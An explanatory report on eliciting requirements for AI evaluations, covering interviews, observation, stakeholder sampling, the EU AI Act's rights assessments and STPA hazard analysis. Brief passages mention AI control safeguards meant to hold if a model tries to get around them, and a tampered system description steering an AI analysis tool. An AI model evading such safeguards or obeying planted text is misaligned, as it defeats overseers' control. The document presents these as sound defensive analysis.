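- The interviewer settles on the wrong meaning. A woman who wanted an automatic baby swing asked for movement that could change. Ferrari assumed that she meant the speed, but she meant the direction.
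- The interviewer picks the right meaning without noticing the other. The researchers include this kind for completeness, since they couldn't observe it.

Ambiguity is a defect in a written requirement, but it can be useful in an interview. An interviewer who admits to being puzzled often gets an explanation that the other person would have skipped. One person describing an app for sorting rubbish mentioned avoiding a fine, but Ferrari didn't know of any fines for sorting it wrongly. It turned out that the person's town kept the bins inside apartment blocks and fined residents who used them incorrectly.

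Ferrari also asked the art historian whether the pictures of paintings were in .jpg or .tiff format. The historian first asked if this mattered, then said there was no digital archive. Many of the pictures were on paper, which the historian hadn't thought relevant to the software.

The researchers judged that 96 percent of the ambiguities in interviews with field experts, and 91 percent of those with software engineers, led to something previously unsaid. These figures are much too high to use as a success rate, because the researchers were judging their own interviews and could count only the ambiguities Ferrari noticed. A misunderstanding that neither person notices reveals nothing and leaves a false requirement in the notes. Ferrari and colleagues present the numbers as background to their ideas, not as a test of them.

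Their examples support using an interviewer who doesn't know the field. In Ferrari's interviews with field experts, 61 percent of the ambiguities revealed an unspoken fact about the field, compared with 12 percent in interviews with software engineers, whose background Ferrari shared. But the gap may have other causes, since the engineers mostly proposed consumer gadgets and most of the expert interviews took place later, when Ferrari was more alert to hidden assumptions. Niknafs and Berry's experiment with outsiders in brainstorming teams was inconclusive, so the case for such an interviewer still rests on examples and expert opinion.

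Naive questions are also risky because they can contain false assumptions, as the question about file formats did. Appan and Browne found that people answer less accurately when an interviewer gives them false information. The art historian corrected the mistake, but a more deferential person might have said ".jpg". Asking "How do you get hold of the pictures?" could have uncovered the same fact without suggesting an answer. Summarising what someone has said helped Ferrari catch several wrong interpretations, but it carries the same risk, so the other person needs a real opportunity to disagree.

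### Watching the work

DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships, was replacing the software that its roughly 1,000 surveyors use to plan inspections and report faults. Its developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and tested the new software with them every two or three months. For *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine surveyors, developers and managers, then spent more than 80 hours accompanying surveyors at work, sometimes through narrow storage tanks and up crane towers.

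On board, they saw that surveyors often had to stop and wait, for example while the crew measured gas levels in a tank. These breaks would have been a good time to enter faults in the application. But the breaks were short and unpredictable, and entering a fault took too many clicks, so the surveyors took photographs or made handwritten notes instead. Neither the surveyors nor the developers had recognised that entering a fault needed to be quick enough to fit into a break. A test of whether the application stores faults correctly would have missed this problem, because the surveyors were avoiding an application that worked.

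DNV had also added a chat function to capture the advice surveyors gave one another. Surveyors used it for simple questions and telephoned about difficult ones, so DNV never captured the most valuable conversations. Before that, DNV had replaced checklists that showed newly added items in red, which presumably helped surveyors who knew most of the lists by heart. Nobody had thought to protect this feature, and surveyors had to search the new system's menus for new items. A hospital could lose something similar if it replaced forms that highlight changes since a patient's last examination with AI summaries that don't.

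In interviews, the surveyors described a simplified version of their job. On a ship, they could point to what was happening and explain it. Watching people work also reveals practices that belong to no single person. Araújo, Araújo and colleagues (2025) note in *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* that such knowledge is often built into an organisation's processes, so an interviewer could question every employee and still not hear anyone describe the whole of it.

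These examples are persuasive, but Sporsem and colleagues didn't compare their observations with another 80 hours of interviews or count the requirements that each method produced. Observation is expensive, and people may behave differently when someone is watching. It also depends on luck, because a researcher who comes a day later can miss a revealing decision. One surveyor, for example, decided within minutes of boarding to check all the explosion-proof lights and went on to find many other faults. He put the decision down to a "gut feeling" based on experience and small clues.

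Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Towards the Unknown Unknowns*, rate common techniques for gathering requirements by the kinds of missing knowledge they can reveal. They say that observation finds needs by chance when experts know them but interviewers don't suspect them. Sporsem and colleagues reply that even a few days on site teach developers how people work, whether or not they find a new requirement. This is a good argument for evaluators too, because they need realistic test inputs as well as a list of needs. However, both claims rest on expert judgement rather than measurements.

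*The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (Palomares, Franch and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish companies, 20 of whom had used meetings or workshops, usually along with other techniques. Sutcliffe and Sawyer think workshops have limited potential for bringing out needs that experts leave unsaid, and DNV's workshop did miss a good deal.

Palomares and colleagues quote only one practitioner who blamed tacit knowledge. This practitioner said that stakeholders had taken some features for granted without telling anyone, so the requirements were missing at the end. Palomares and colleagues note that none of the earlier studies they compared with their own had identified tacit knowledge as a challenge. These findings are weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a team that never learns of a need can't report that someone failed to mention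 it. They also cite surveys from Austria and Brazil in which incomplete or hidden requirements were among the most common complaints, and tacit knowledge may have caused some of these.

### Asking about a particular case

An evaluator who can't spend days on site can ask an expert about a recent case that nearly went wrong. This gives the expert a real situation to describe, as the ship did for the surveyors. The evaluator can then ask what happened first, who noticed, and what they did about it.

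In one of Ferrari's interviews, asking for examples brought out a requirement that the expert had not stated. A doctor wanted software to help general practitioners identify skin diseases, and said that the main problem was unnecessary visits to dermatologists. When Ferrari asked for the most frequent examples, the doctor began to list some, then described patients who had received an antihistamine when they needed an antibiotic. Ferrari pointed out that this was a wrong treatment rather than an unnecessary visit. The doctor hesitated for ten seconds, then said that the main aim was to help general practitioners recognise when a disease could be severe. An evaluator who had accepted the first answer would have counted unnecessary referrals and given a perfect score to software that never referred anyone.

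In experiments on prompts, too, questions about how people carry out a task tend to bring out more than general ones. But none of these studies tested questions about near misses. Reichental (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Interview Techniques*, surveyed practitioners on small software projects and found that neither the structure of an interview nor the specificity of its questions had a strong effect on how well it drew out tacit knowledge. The sample was small and the measures were unvalidated, so the study could have missed a useful effect. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't assume that more specific questions will bring out the requirements deployers leave unsaid.

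People also can't describe near misses they didn't notice. If a summary mistakenly lists a patient's next visit as due in ten years instead of three, everyone at the hospital may remember that day as uneventful.

### Showing people an output

A nurse who can't say what makes a summary look wrong may still sort good summaries from bad ones. An evaluator can show her a set of real or invented summaries, ask which she would trust, and look for what the rejected ones have in common. If no rule emerges, the summaries and her verdicts can still serve as test cases.

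However, what people see affects what they say. Aranda and colleagues describe a study by Engelbrektsson, who held four focus groups about the design of a new tram. Some groups saw a real tram, and others saw slides of people using one. The slides prompted more comments about the entrance and doors, possibly because some pictures made the steep steps hard to ignore. A realistic demonstration may not be the best way to uncover every kind of need, so an evaluator should show varied outputs, including some with serious faults that are easy to overlook.

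Sutcliffe and Sawyer think prototypes have limited potential to bring out needs that interviewers don't suspect. DNV's experience supports them, because its regular test sessions took place over video calls, far from any ship. Changi Airport's experience is more encouraging, since its team revised its priorities after seeing simulated conversations. Neither case included a comparison group. The difference may be whether people see an output as part of a realistic task, so an evaluator could ask a clerk to book an appointment from a summary instead of asking whether the summary is clear.

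### Trust

Burnay and Snoeck asked 22 stakeholders in Belgian software projects how much they would need to trust an engineer before discussing each of the 12 topics, on a scale from −3 (total mistrust) to +3 (total trust). The average was −0.11, and nine topics required a score of zero or less, so the stakeholders were generally willing to discuss most topics with an engineer they didn't particularly trust. They needed more trust to discuss sensitive subjects such as company strategy, relationships between colleagues and internal measures of success.

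People also listed company strategy among the topics they would raise unasked, so they can readily bring up a subject with one interviewer but not with another. The engineer's reputation and a long-term relationship with the company mattered a great deal, while a lack of expertise reduced trust. A newcomer sent to ask naive questions may therefore be trusted less. It may help to bring a respected colleague, or to explain at the start why some questions will sound basic.

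The survey measured how much trust people thought they would need, but didn't check what they actually told anyone. The analysts passed the questionnaire to the stakeholders, who may have been people the analysts already got on with. The topics didn't include respondents' own mistakes. People probably need more trust to discuss an error that hurt someone than the company's history, but Burnay and Snoeck's results don't show how much more.

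### Deliberate silence

Some people understand the question and know the answer but have good reason not to give it. A hospital's lawyers may not want a written account of a missed cancer. A bank may refuse to explain how a fraudster could misuse its assistant, because the explanation would help fraudsters. An employee may be hiding from a manager a shortcut such as pasting patients' details into a public chatbot. Watching the employee work is unlikely to reveal the shortcut, since the employee can avoid it for a day.

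Trusting the interviewer doesn't remove legal risk, so experts may still hold back. Before the interview, the evaluator and the deployer can agree in writing on who will see the notes and what the deployer may remove. The evaluator shouldn't promise complete secrecy, because a court may be able to demand the notes. Employees should have the chance to talk without their manager present.

An evaluator can also ask for a requirement without asking what led to it. They can write a test from "The polyp count must match the report" even if the hospital never says whether a wrong count has harmed anyone. Sutcliffe and colleagues suggest that card sorting can help when experts are withholding something. This may be because a person can put "wrong polyp count" in the pile of serious errors without admitting that it has happened. The evaluator does lose useful detail, including how often the error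 occurs and what usually catches it.

None of the studies tested these measures against deliberate silence, and some deployers will still refuse to answer. The evaluator should then record that the deployer declined to discuss the subject. If the evaluator writes "no incidents" instead, whoever designs the tests may leave out the failure the deployer was most worried about.

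## Omitted stakeholders and unrepresentative samples

Even a skilled interviewer learns only from the people they interview. An evaluator can miss people within one deployer, such as a hospital's clerks, or leave out whole kinds of deployer, such as small private clinics. Interviewing more people at the hospital would help the evaluator learn what the clerks need, but not what the clinics need.

### Asking people whom else to ask

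In 2007 University College London (UCL) replaced its separate access controls for places such as the library and fitness centre with a single card system. The project, called RALIC (Replacement Access, Library and ID Card), served about 30,000 users. Two years later Soo Ling Lim, a doctoral researcher at UCL, used it to study how to find a project's stakeholders. *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* (2013), a blog post that reanalyses Lim's data, describes the study.

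Lim began with 22 names and 28 roles. She used snowball sampling, asking people to name others with a stake in the project, then asking those they recommended to do the same. After four rounds, 61 responses had produced 127 names and 70 roles.

She also tried starting from a ready-made list of 50 people, some of whom she had added as decoys. The people on the list marked which of the others they considered stakeholders, and they could suggest more. This produced only 76 names and 39 roles. The ready-made list may have narrowed people's thinking, as risk lists can, but the open version also had more rounds in which people could add names.

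*StakeNet* (Lim, Quercia and Finkelstein, 2010) treats stakeholders' recommendations of other stakeholders as links in a social network and uses them to rank stakeholders by influence. From surveys and interviews with 68 stakeholders, Lim et al. report that the method found a high proportion of the relevant people and roles, including a critical role whose omission had significantly affected the project's success.

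*StakeRare* (Lim and Finkelstein, 2012) extended the method to requirements, using data from 87 stakeholders. Each person rated an initial list of requirements, and software then suggested other requirements that people with similar ratings had considered important. Lim and Finkelstein found that the resulting list was more complete and better prioritised than the project's own list, and took a fraction of the time to produce.

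To judge completeness, Lim compiled a reference list of 85 people from interviews and from project documents running from the start until after the system went live. By then, people knew who had turned out to matter. Someone asked in 2009 might name the overlooked role because its absence had caused trouble, though they might not have thought of it during planning. Hindsight could have shaped both the recommendations and the reference list, which would make the method look better than it is at the start of a project.

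At least 42 of the 127 recommended people weren't on the reference list, and some roles on that list never came up in the surveys. The extra people may have been marginal, or the reference list may have been incomplete. However, the growth from 28 roles to 70 doesn't depend on the reference list and is the most useful result for an evaluator. At a hospital, the evaluator could end every interview by asking who else uses the summaries and who has to fix the problem when one is wrong.

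StakeRare's ranking is less suitable for safety work because it gives more weight to the ratings of people with more influence on the project. That may be reasonable for a university deciding which features to pay for, but patients have almost no influence on a hospital's software, so their requirements would rank near the bottom. Patients may not even be named as stakeholders, since staff tend to recommend people they work with. Asking staff for roles as well as names makes it more likely that someone will mention patients.

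### Other ways of identifying stakeholders

The RALIC studies at least included a comparison for their results. *A systematic literature review of stakeholder identification methods in requirements elicitation* (Pacheco and Garcia, 2012) narrowed about 980 references to 47 studies and found that researchers hadn't validated most of the methods. Only two of the studies dealt with what happens to requirements when a project identifies the wrong people. Of the 40 that described methods, six did little more than list possible stakeholders. Several also didn't cover how to tell when a project has found enough people.

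Pacheco and Garcia suggest that projects identify stakeholders badly because the task seems self-evident. A team may assume that the only stakeholders are the client, the direct users and the developers. It may also rely on whoever is easiest to reach, which avoids disagreements in the short term. An AI evaluator whose only contact at a bank is a product manager could easily make both mistakes.

Some newer frameworks for checking AI projects cover stakeholder engagement. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) grades a team on whether it has engaged none, some or most of the relevant stakeholders, or representatives of all the relevant groups. This scale discourages teams from consulting only one convenient group. But an assessor who doesn't know that clerks book from the summaries could give the top grade to a team that never spoke to the clerks. The assessor should also ask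 how the team compiled its list of groups.

### When a group agrees too easily

An evaluator could save time by bringing the clerks, nurses and specialists together in one meeting, but they might agree to requirements they privately think are wrong. *The Role of the Abilene Paradox in Group Requirements Elicitation Processes* (Appan, Mellarkod and Browne, 2005) takes its title from a story about four people who drove 106 miles through a Texas dust storm to eat a bad meal in Abilene. None of them had wanted to go, but each thought the others did.

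In the experiment, 64 business students first rated possible features of a shopping website, such as background music, on a seven-point scale. A week later, each student joined what seemed to be an ordinary planning meeting with an analyst and four other participants, who were actors working for the researchers. The group discussed four features on which the student had expressed a strong view, and the student always spoke last. All the actors took the opposite view on the first two features, and one actor sided with the student on the other two.

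Twenty-four students received no special instructions. Another 20 were told that anyone who disagreed with the group would have to write a page explaining why. The remaining 20 were told that the other group members could award them up to five points of course credit. Appan and colleagues conclude that people will agree with a group even when this contradicts what they said earlier.

The scoring can't fully separate false agreement from a real change of mind. Appan and colleagues counted any difference between the survey and the meeting, so a student who found the actors' arguments convincing would have counted too. The students also had little reason to care about the website. A nurse would probably care more about wrong summaries and so might speak up, but she would also risk more by contradicting her manager.

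Appan and colleagues recommend letting people contribute anonymously online, or appointing someone to argue against the majority. They also cite Solomon Asch's research, which found that people conform much less when at least one other person dissents. An evaluator could interview staff separately first, then bring an unattributed list of their concerns to the meeting, though in a small department everyone may be able to guess who raised a concern. Inviting two clerks instead of one would give each a possible ally.

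### Who can speak for whom

A spokesperson may not know how the staff work, which the evaluator can fix by talking to the staff. Conflicting interests are harder to fix. *SAFFRON* (2018), which reused the RALIC data, notes that the RALIC project's more than 60 stakeholder groups had different and sometimes conflicting requirements. For example, a library manager wants to control who comes in, while a student representative may worry about what the card system records about students.

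Conflicts can be sharper when an AI system makes decisions about people. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. The bank's records show which borrowers failed to repay, so its spokesperson can describe those errors in detail. But an applicant whom the model wrongly rejected never becomes a borrower, so that mistake doesn't appear in the records. The applicant may know that the bank relied on an old address or confused two people with the same name. An evaluator could use the applicant's experience to derive a requirement that the system explain refusals in enough detail for someone to spot wrong data.

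Customers can't always speak for affected persons either. A company that buys a tool for screening job candidates can switch to another supplier, but a candidate usually can't choose which tool is used. Affected persons therefore have a claim to be heard even if they have no new information to offer. A bank and its applicants, for example, may disagree about how many wrong refusals are tolerable, because the answer depends partly on who should bear the harm from mistakes.

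People affected by an AI system may not understand it, and a few of them can't represent everyone. They may also want things that would harm others, such as a full account of a bank's fraud checks. These are good reasons to ask about their experience rather than the technology, and to record conflicting requirements separately. The evaluator doesn't have to accept every demand, but whoever chooses among the demands should know what each group wanted.

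Finding affected people takes more effort than finding staff. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a study of how AI projects recruit participants, distinguishes "decision subjects", the people a decision is about, from the people who use the decision. Projects can recruit through universities, unions, advocacy groups and other non-governmental organisations, but these mostly reach people already in touch with them. They would probably miss someone who quietly gave up after being refused a loan. The study also introduces a public database where projects can record how they recruited each group.

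### What Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 27 of the AI Act will require some deployers to think about affected persons before using a high-risk AI system. According to the official text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. High-risk systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

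These deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, the categories of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to those people. They must also describe human oversight and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the authority that supervises the market and update the information if it changes.

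Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to consult affected people. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups where appropriate (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A bank could therefore write "loan applicants" in the assessment and list their risks without speaking to any of them. In similar cases, it may also rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's provider, who may know even less about the bank's applicants. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) includes participation in a suggested method for such assessments, but its advice, written for EU-funded researchers, isn't binding.

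Deployers don't have to comply with the obligation until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (November 2026). The EU had planned to apply most of the Act from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment was published on 24 July 2026, according to law firm Cuatrecasas' notice *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

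High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028 to comply with the EU AI Act, but Article 27 requires an assessment only for systems on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. A European hospital with a tool like Changi General's would probably not need this assessment, because the Act would more likely treat the tool as part of a medical device.

Deployers will have to use an official template, and the Commission is taking comments on a draft until 15 January 2027. A completed template could be a useful starting point for an evaluator because it lists the groups the deployer expects to affect. The evaluator could then ask which of those groups the deployer consulted, and recruit people from the others.

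### The chance of hearing about a rare need

The other kind of omission occurs when a study leaves out whole deployers. Suppose a share *p* of all deployers have a certain need. One deployer picked at random lacks it with probability 1 − p, and *n* deployers picked independently all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes at least one deployer with the need is therefore:

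1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 percent of deployers have the need, a random sample of 17, the number in the Singapore pilot, has a 58 percent chance of including at least one of them. But some will not mention it. If only half of them mention it, *p* in the formula falls to 2.5 percent, and the evaluator's chance of hearing about the need drops to 35 percent.

| Share of deployers with the need | Chance that 17 deployers include one | Chance that one mentions it, if half would | Deployers needed for a 95 percent chance of a mention |
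|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 98 percent | 83 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 58 percent | 35 percent | 119 |
| 1 percent | 16 percent | 8 percent | 598 |

If 20 different needs each affected 5 percent of deployers, an evaluator who interviewed 17 deployers could expect to miss about 13 of the needs. Better interviews help as much as a larger sample. Persuading all the deployers who have a need to mention it, instead of half of them, would cut the number of deployers required in the middle row from 119 to 59.

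The calculation assumes that the evaluator picks deployers at random and that one deployer's failure to mention a need doesn't make another's more likely. The Singapore deployers were volunteers, so the percentages illustrate what a sample of that size could achieve, not what the pilot achieved. Deployers may also fail to mention a need for the same reason. If the interviewer's first question points them elsewhere, interviewing 119 deployers instead of 17 may still not reveal the need.

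### Estimating how many needs are still missing

After a round of interviews, an evaluator can estimate how many needs remain unheard from how often each one came up. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species. If many species in a survey turned up at only one site, there are probably others that didn't turn up at all. The statistician Anne Chao developed a formula for this, known as Chao2:

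Estimated total = S + ((m − 1)/m) × Q₁²/(2 × Q₂)

For interviews, S is the number of different needs heard, m is the number of deployers, Q₁ is the number of needs that exactly one deployer named, and Q₂ is the number that exactly two named. Suppose 12 deployers name 40 different needs, of which 14 come up once and seven come up twice:

(11/12) × 14²/(2 × 7) ≈ 12.8

The estimated total is then about 53 needs, of which the evaluator has heard 40, or about 76 percent. A thirteenth deployer would probably add about one new need, since 14 of the needs were each named by only one of the first 12 deployers.

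The second part of the formula estimates the number of needs that no deployer named. This estimate would be right on average if every need were equally likely to come up in an interview, but some needs are much easier to mention than others. The easy ones soon come up three or more times and drop out of the calculation, while many of the hard ones are never mentioned. This makes the estimate too low on average, so 13 is best read as a minimum and 76 percent as a maximum. With only 12 deployers, the result can also be too high or too low by chance.

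The estimate also depends heavily on how the evaluator groups the answers. One deployer might say "wrong number of polyps" and another "growths missing from the summary". If the evaluator treats each of two such pairs as a single need, the number of needs named once falls from 14 to 10, and the number named twice rises from seven to nine. The estimate of unheard needs falls from 13 to about five. Two people should therefore group the answers independently and see how much their estimates differ.

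Shared prompts can make coverage look better than it is. If an interviewer reads every deployer a list of seven of the 14 needs that only one deployer had named, and everyone agrees that these matter, Q₁ falls to seven. The estimate of unheard needs then drops to about three and coverage appears to rise to 93 percent, even though the evaluator has learned of no new needs. The formula should include only needs that people raise before seeing a list.

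A convenience sample, made up of whoever is easiest to reach, can make coverage look too high. If all 12 deployers are banks that the evaluator already knows, they may share the same supplier and the same worries. Few needs will then come up only once, which raises the estimate. At best, the result describes banks like those 12, and it can't show what hospitals need. The formula also doesn't account for needs that no interviewee could have named, such as a requirement known only to rejected applicants when the evaluator speaks only to bank staff.

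### Choosing deployers

A stratified sample can keep small but important groups from being left out. The evaluator divides deployers into groups, for instance by industry or size, and picks some at random from each. Suppose there are 1,000 deployers, of which 50 are hospitals. A simple random sample of 20 has more than a one-in-three chance of including no hospitals. If half of hospitals have a certain need and half of those would mention it, reserving five of the 20 places for hospitals raises the chance of hearing about it from about 22 percent to 76 percent.

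Hospitals would then make up a quarter of the sample but only a twentieth of all deployers, so the evaluator would need to give their answers less weight when estimating how common a need is overall. Stratified sampling also requires a list to draw from, and evaluators rarely have a complete list of organisations that use AI. They can sometimes start from a register of hospitals or licensed banks and ask each one whether it uses AI. This also reaches organisations that tried a system and gave it up.

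Snowball sampling doesn't need a list. It worked well at UCL partly because people in one organisation know who does what. Among deployers, it can reach unusual users whom no register identifies, especially if the evaluator asks, "Who uses this kind of system in a way that would worry you?" But well-connected organisations get more recommendations, and people tend to know others like themselves. Starting from several unrelated deployers reduces this problem, though it may still miss a clinic that nobody in the field has heard of. The share of sampled deployers who name a need wouldn't be a reliable estimate of the share among all deployers.

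Volunteers are the cheapest to recruit, and they may be more willing to share documents and spend time on tests. But organisations that are short of staff, or worried about what a test would find, are less likely to volunteer. The European Commission invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test its draft template. If too many volunteer, it may select a balanced mix of uses, organisation types, sizes and member states. This prevents large companies in one country from taking every place, but it can't bring in the kinds of deployer that didn't volunteer.

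Even a random sample becomes partly voluntary if most of the invited deployers decline. An evaluator who invites 200 and hears from 20 should ask the others one short question, such as what they use AI for. If most of those who declined use it for decisions about individuals while most participants use it to draft emails, the study probably missed needs related to those decisions.

A small study of deployers' needs can sensibly start with a stratified sample, so that it includes each important kind of deployer, and then use recommendations to look for unusual cases. It should report the two groups separately, because only the stratified sample can support estimates of how common a need is, and only if enough of the invited deployers took part.

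### Why frequent needs aren't always the most serious

Counting how often deployers mention a need doesn't show which needs to test first. A need can come up often because many deployers have it, because it is easy to talk about, or because the interviewer asked about it, and none of these makes it more dangerous to ignore. Eleven of 12 hospitals might complain that summaries are badly worded, while only one mentions that the tool sometimes mixes up two patients. Pacheco and Garcia give a similar warning about their own counts, which show how many papers raised an issue and not how important it is.

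Severe failures may be mentioned less often than minor ones, since fewer people have seen them and deployers are more reluctant to discuss them. An evaluator who discards every need named only once to remove noise could discard the most important one. It is better to check such a need with a second person or against records, and to judge its severity separately.

*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European method for EU-funded AI researchers that keeps these judgements apart. It rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores. It doesn't average the results across rights, so mild effects on several rights can't offset a severe effect on privacy, for example.

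The number of deployers who mention a problem isn't a good measure of how often it happens. Deployers also shouldn't be the only ones to judge how severe a problem is. A bank may regard a wrongly refused application as one lost customer, but the applicant may lose a home because of it.

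## Requirements from hazard analysis, incidents and usage records

Interviews uncover only the needs that people remember, think worth mentioning and are willing to discuss. An evaluator can identify needs without relying on interviews, either by analyzing a system's design before anything has gone wrong or by examining records of what the system has done.

### How STPA works

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. One influential method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has been developing since 2004. Older methods mostly cover failures of individual parts, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that vibrates as it unfolds its landing legs. The vibration triggers a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air, so the computer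 switches off the thruster and the craft crashes.

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the analysis into four steps:

1. List the losses that stakeholders can't accept, such as a death or a leak of sensitive information. Then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Reversing a hazard gives a first safety requirement, such as "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".
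2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back.
3. Go through each order, or control action, and ask when it would be unsafe. A controller may fail to give an order that is needed or give one that is dangerous. It may also give an order at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about or how the system could fail to carry out a safe one. Derive further requirements and test cases from them.

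Each requirement traces back to a loss, so the evaluator can always explain why a test exists. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming parts of the system when describing a hazard. "Brake failure", for example, is only one cause of a vehicle getting too close to something, and an analyst who starts with brakes may overlook the others.

The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. If the system is only Changi General Hospital's summary tool, a wrong polyp count is a hazard. If it is the whole endoscopy unit, the wrong count is one possible cause of a larger hazard, a patient whose next examination is overdue. The unit includes the clerks who book appointments, so the analyst has to consider their work even if nobody has interviewed them.

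### A bank's refund agent

Suppose a bank has an AI customer-service agent that can refund fees and disputed card payments of up to $200. It must pass larger cases to staff. The bank wants to prevent two losses: a customer being unable to pay for essentials (L1), and the bank losing money (L2). The analyst identifies two hazards:

- H1: A customer is still waiting for money that the bank owes them. This could lead to L1.
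- H2: Refund money is in the account of someone who isn't owed it. This could lead to L2, and also to L1 if the bank takes the money back after the customer has spent it.

In the control structure, managers set the refund limit and the agent orders refunds. The payment system moves the money and reports back to the agent. Staff approve larger refunds and reverse mistakes. The table applies the third step to one control action, ordering a refund.

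| How the action could be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't order a refund | The bank charged a fee twice, but the agent refuses to return the second one | H1 |
| The agent orders a refund it shouldn't | It refunds a payment that it has already refunded | H2 |
| The timing is wrong | It refunds a purchase just before the shop's own refund arrives, so the customer gets both | H2 |
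| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | The bank overcharged a customer for 12 months, but the agent refunds only three | H1 |

The second row could come about as follows. The agent orders an $80 refund, and the payment system sends the money but responds so slowly that the agent receives a time-out message. The agent treats the refund as failed and orders another. The payment system has correctly carried out two valid orders, and the customer has $80 too much. The analyst can derive two requirements from this scenario:

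- After a time-out, the agent must check whether the first refund went through before ordering another.
- If the bank has paid twice, it must warn the customer before taking the money back.

An evaluator can test the first requirement with a simulated payment system that sends the money and then times out. Prompts that try to trick the agent into giving undeserved refunds wouldn't reveal this problem. Interviews might not either, since customers who receive an extra $80 have little reason to complain.

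STPA still depends on stakeholders to choose the losses and on the analyst to draw the control structure correctly. If this bank had listed only L2, the analyst might never have written the second requirement. If call-centre staff can also issue refunds but the diagram omits them, the analyst won't notice that a customer could get one refund from the agent and another by telephone. People often miss such omissions, so it is worth having someone from the call centre check the diagram. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so the analyst may end up with far more scenarios than anyone has time to test.

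### Applying hazard analysis to AI

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 practitioners at six companies, all working on the social and ethical risks of machine learning systems, what they thought of using STPA for those systems. The researchers also showed them Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older method in which engineers list how each part or step could fail, score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to get a priority number.

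The interviews suggested that both methods could give companies a useful structure for assessing risks but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Participants gave first impressions in hour-long interviews, and only two were engineers, so the study can't show whether AI teams using the methods would find requirements they would otherwise miss. Rismani and colleagues also cite a study in which Martelaro and others interviewed eight practitioners and concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools can't readily support machine learning. Teams had little incentive to use such tools and tended to underestimate the work involved.

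Mylius (2025) has since applied STPA to language models in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, which analyses a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch concerns AI control, the use of safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes of failure that less structured methods may miss. The analysis covered one safety case and developed scenarios for only some of the unsafe actions, so it is evidence that STPA can be useful for AI, but it doesn't show how much STPA adds.

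*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines an AI tool that carries out safety analysis. The control structure includes the language model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. Hazards include a model call that the system doesn't log, a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. All of these come from the software and people around the model, so a benchmark that only sends prompts to the model would miss them. An agent that prepares reports for a bank could have similar problems.

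The amount of work STPA requires may limit its use more than doubts about its value do. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models to help engineers draft unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and Mylius also expects models to take over part of the work. This could make STPA practical for smaller deployers. But an engineer would still have to check the drafts, and the hazards described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* would then apply to the evaluator's own tools.

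### Do different methods find different hazards?

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to combinations of causes. They had 21 students apply the methods to the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. STPA produced a larger number of distinct software safety requirements. It also took these inexperienced analysts longer, so some of the extra requirements may have come from the extra time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the requirements without weighing how serious they were.

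Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a system that helps cars avoid collisions. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, with 13 in common, making 30 different hazards. They conclude that the methods deliver similar results, but FMEA alone would have missed nine of the 30 and STPA alone eight.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards neither method found. If the two methods found hazards independently of each other, the estimated total would be:

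21 × 22/13 ≈ 36

Together the two analyses would then have missed five or six. Like the Chao2 estimate of unheard needs, this figure is best read as a minimum. Different researchers did the two analyses, so some of the differences may come from the people rather than the methods. Either way, an evaluator with time for two analyses would probably learn more by giving them to different people using different methods than by repeating the first.

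Sulaman and colleagues also show why FMEA's priority numbers should be used with care. They scored each failure from one to five for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the scores. An attacker impersonating a measuring device scored five, one and three, giving a priority number of only 15, compared with 80 for the highest-ranked failures. An evaluator who tested hazards in order of priority number might never reach a rare but catastrophic one.

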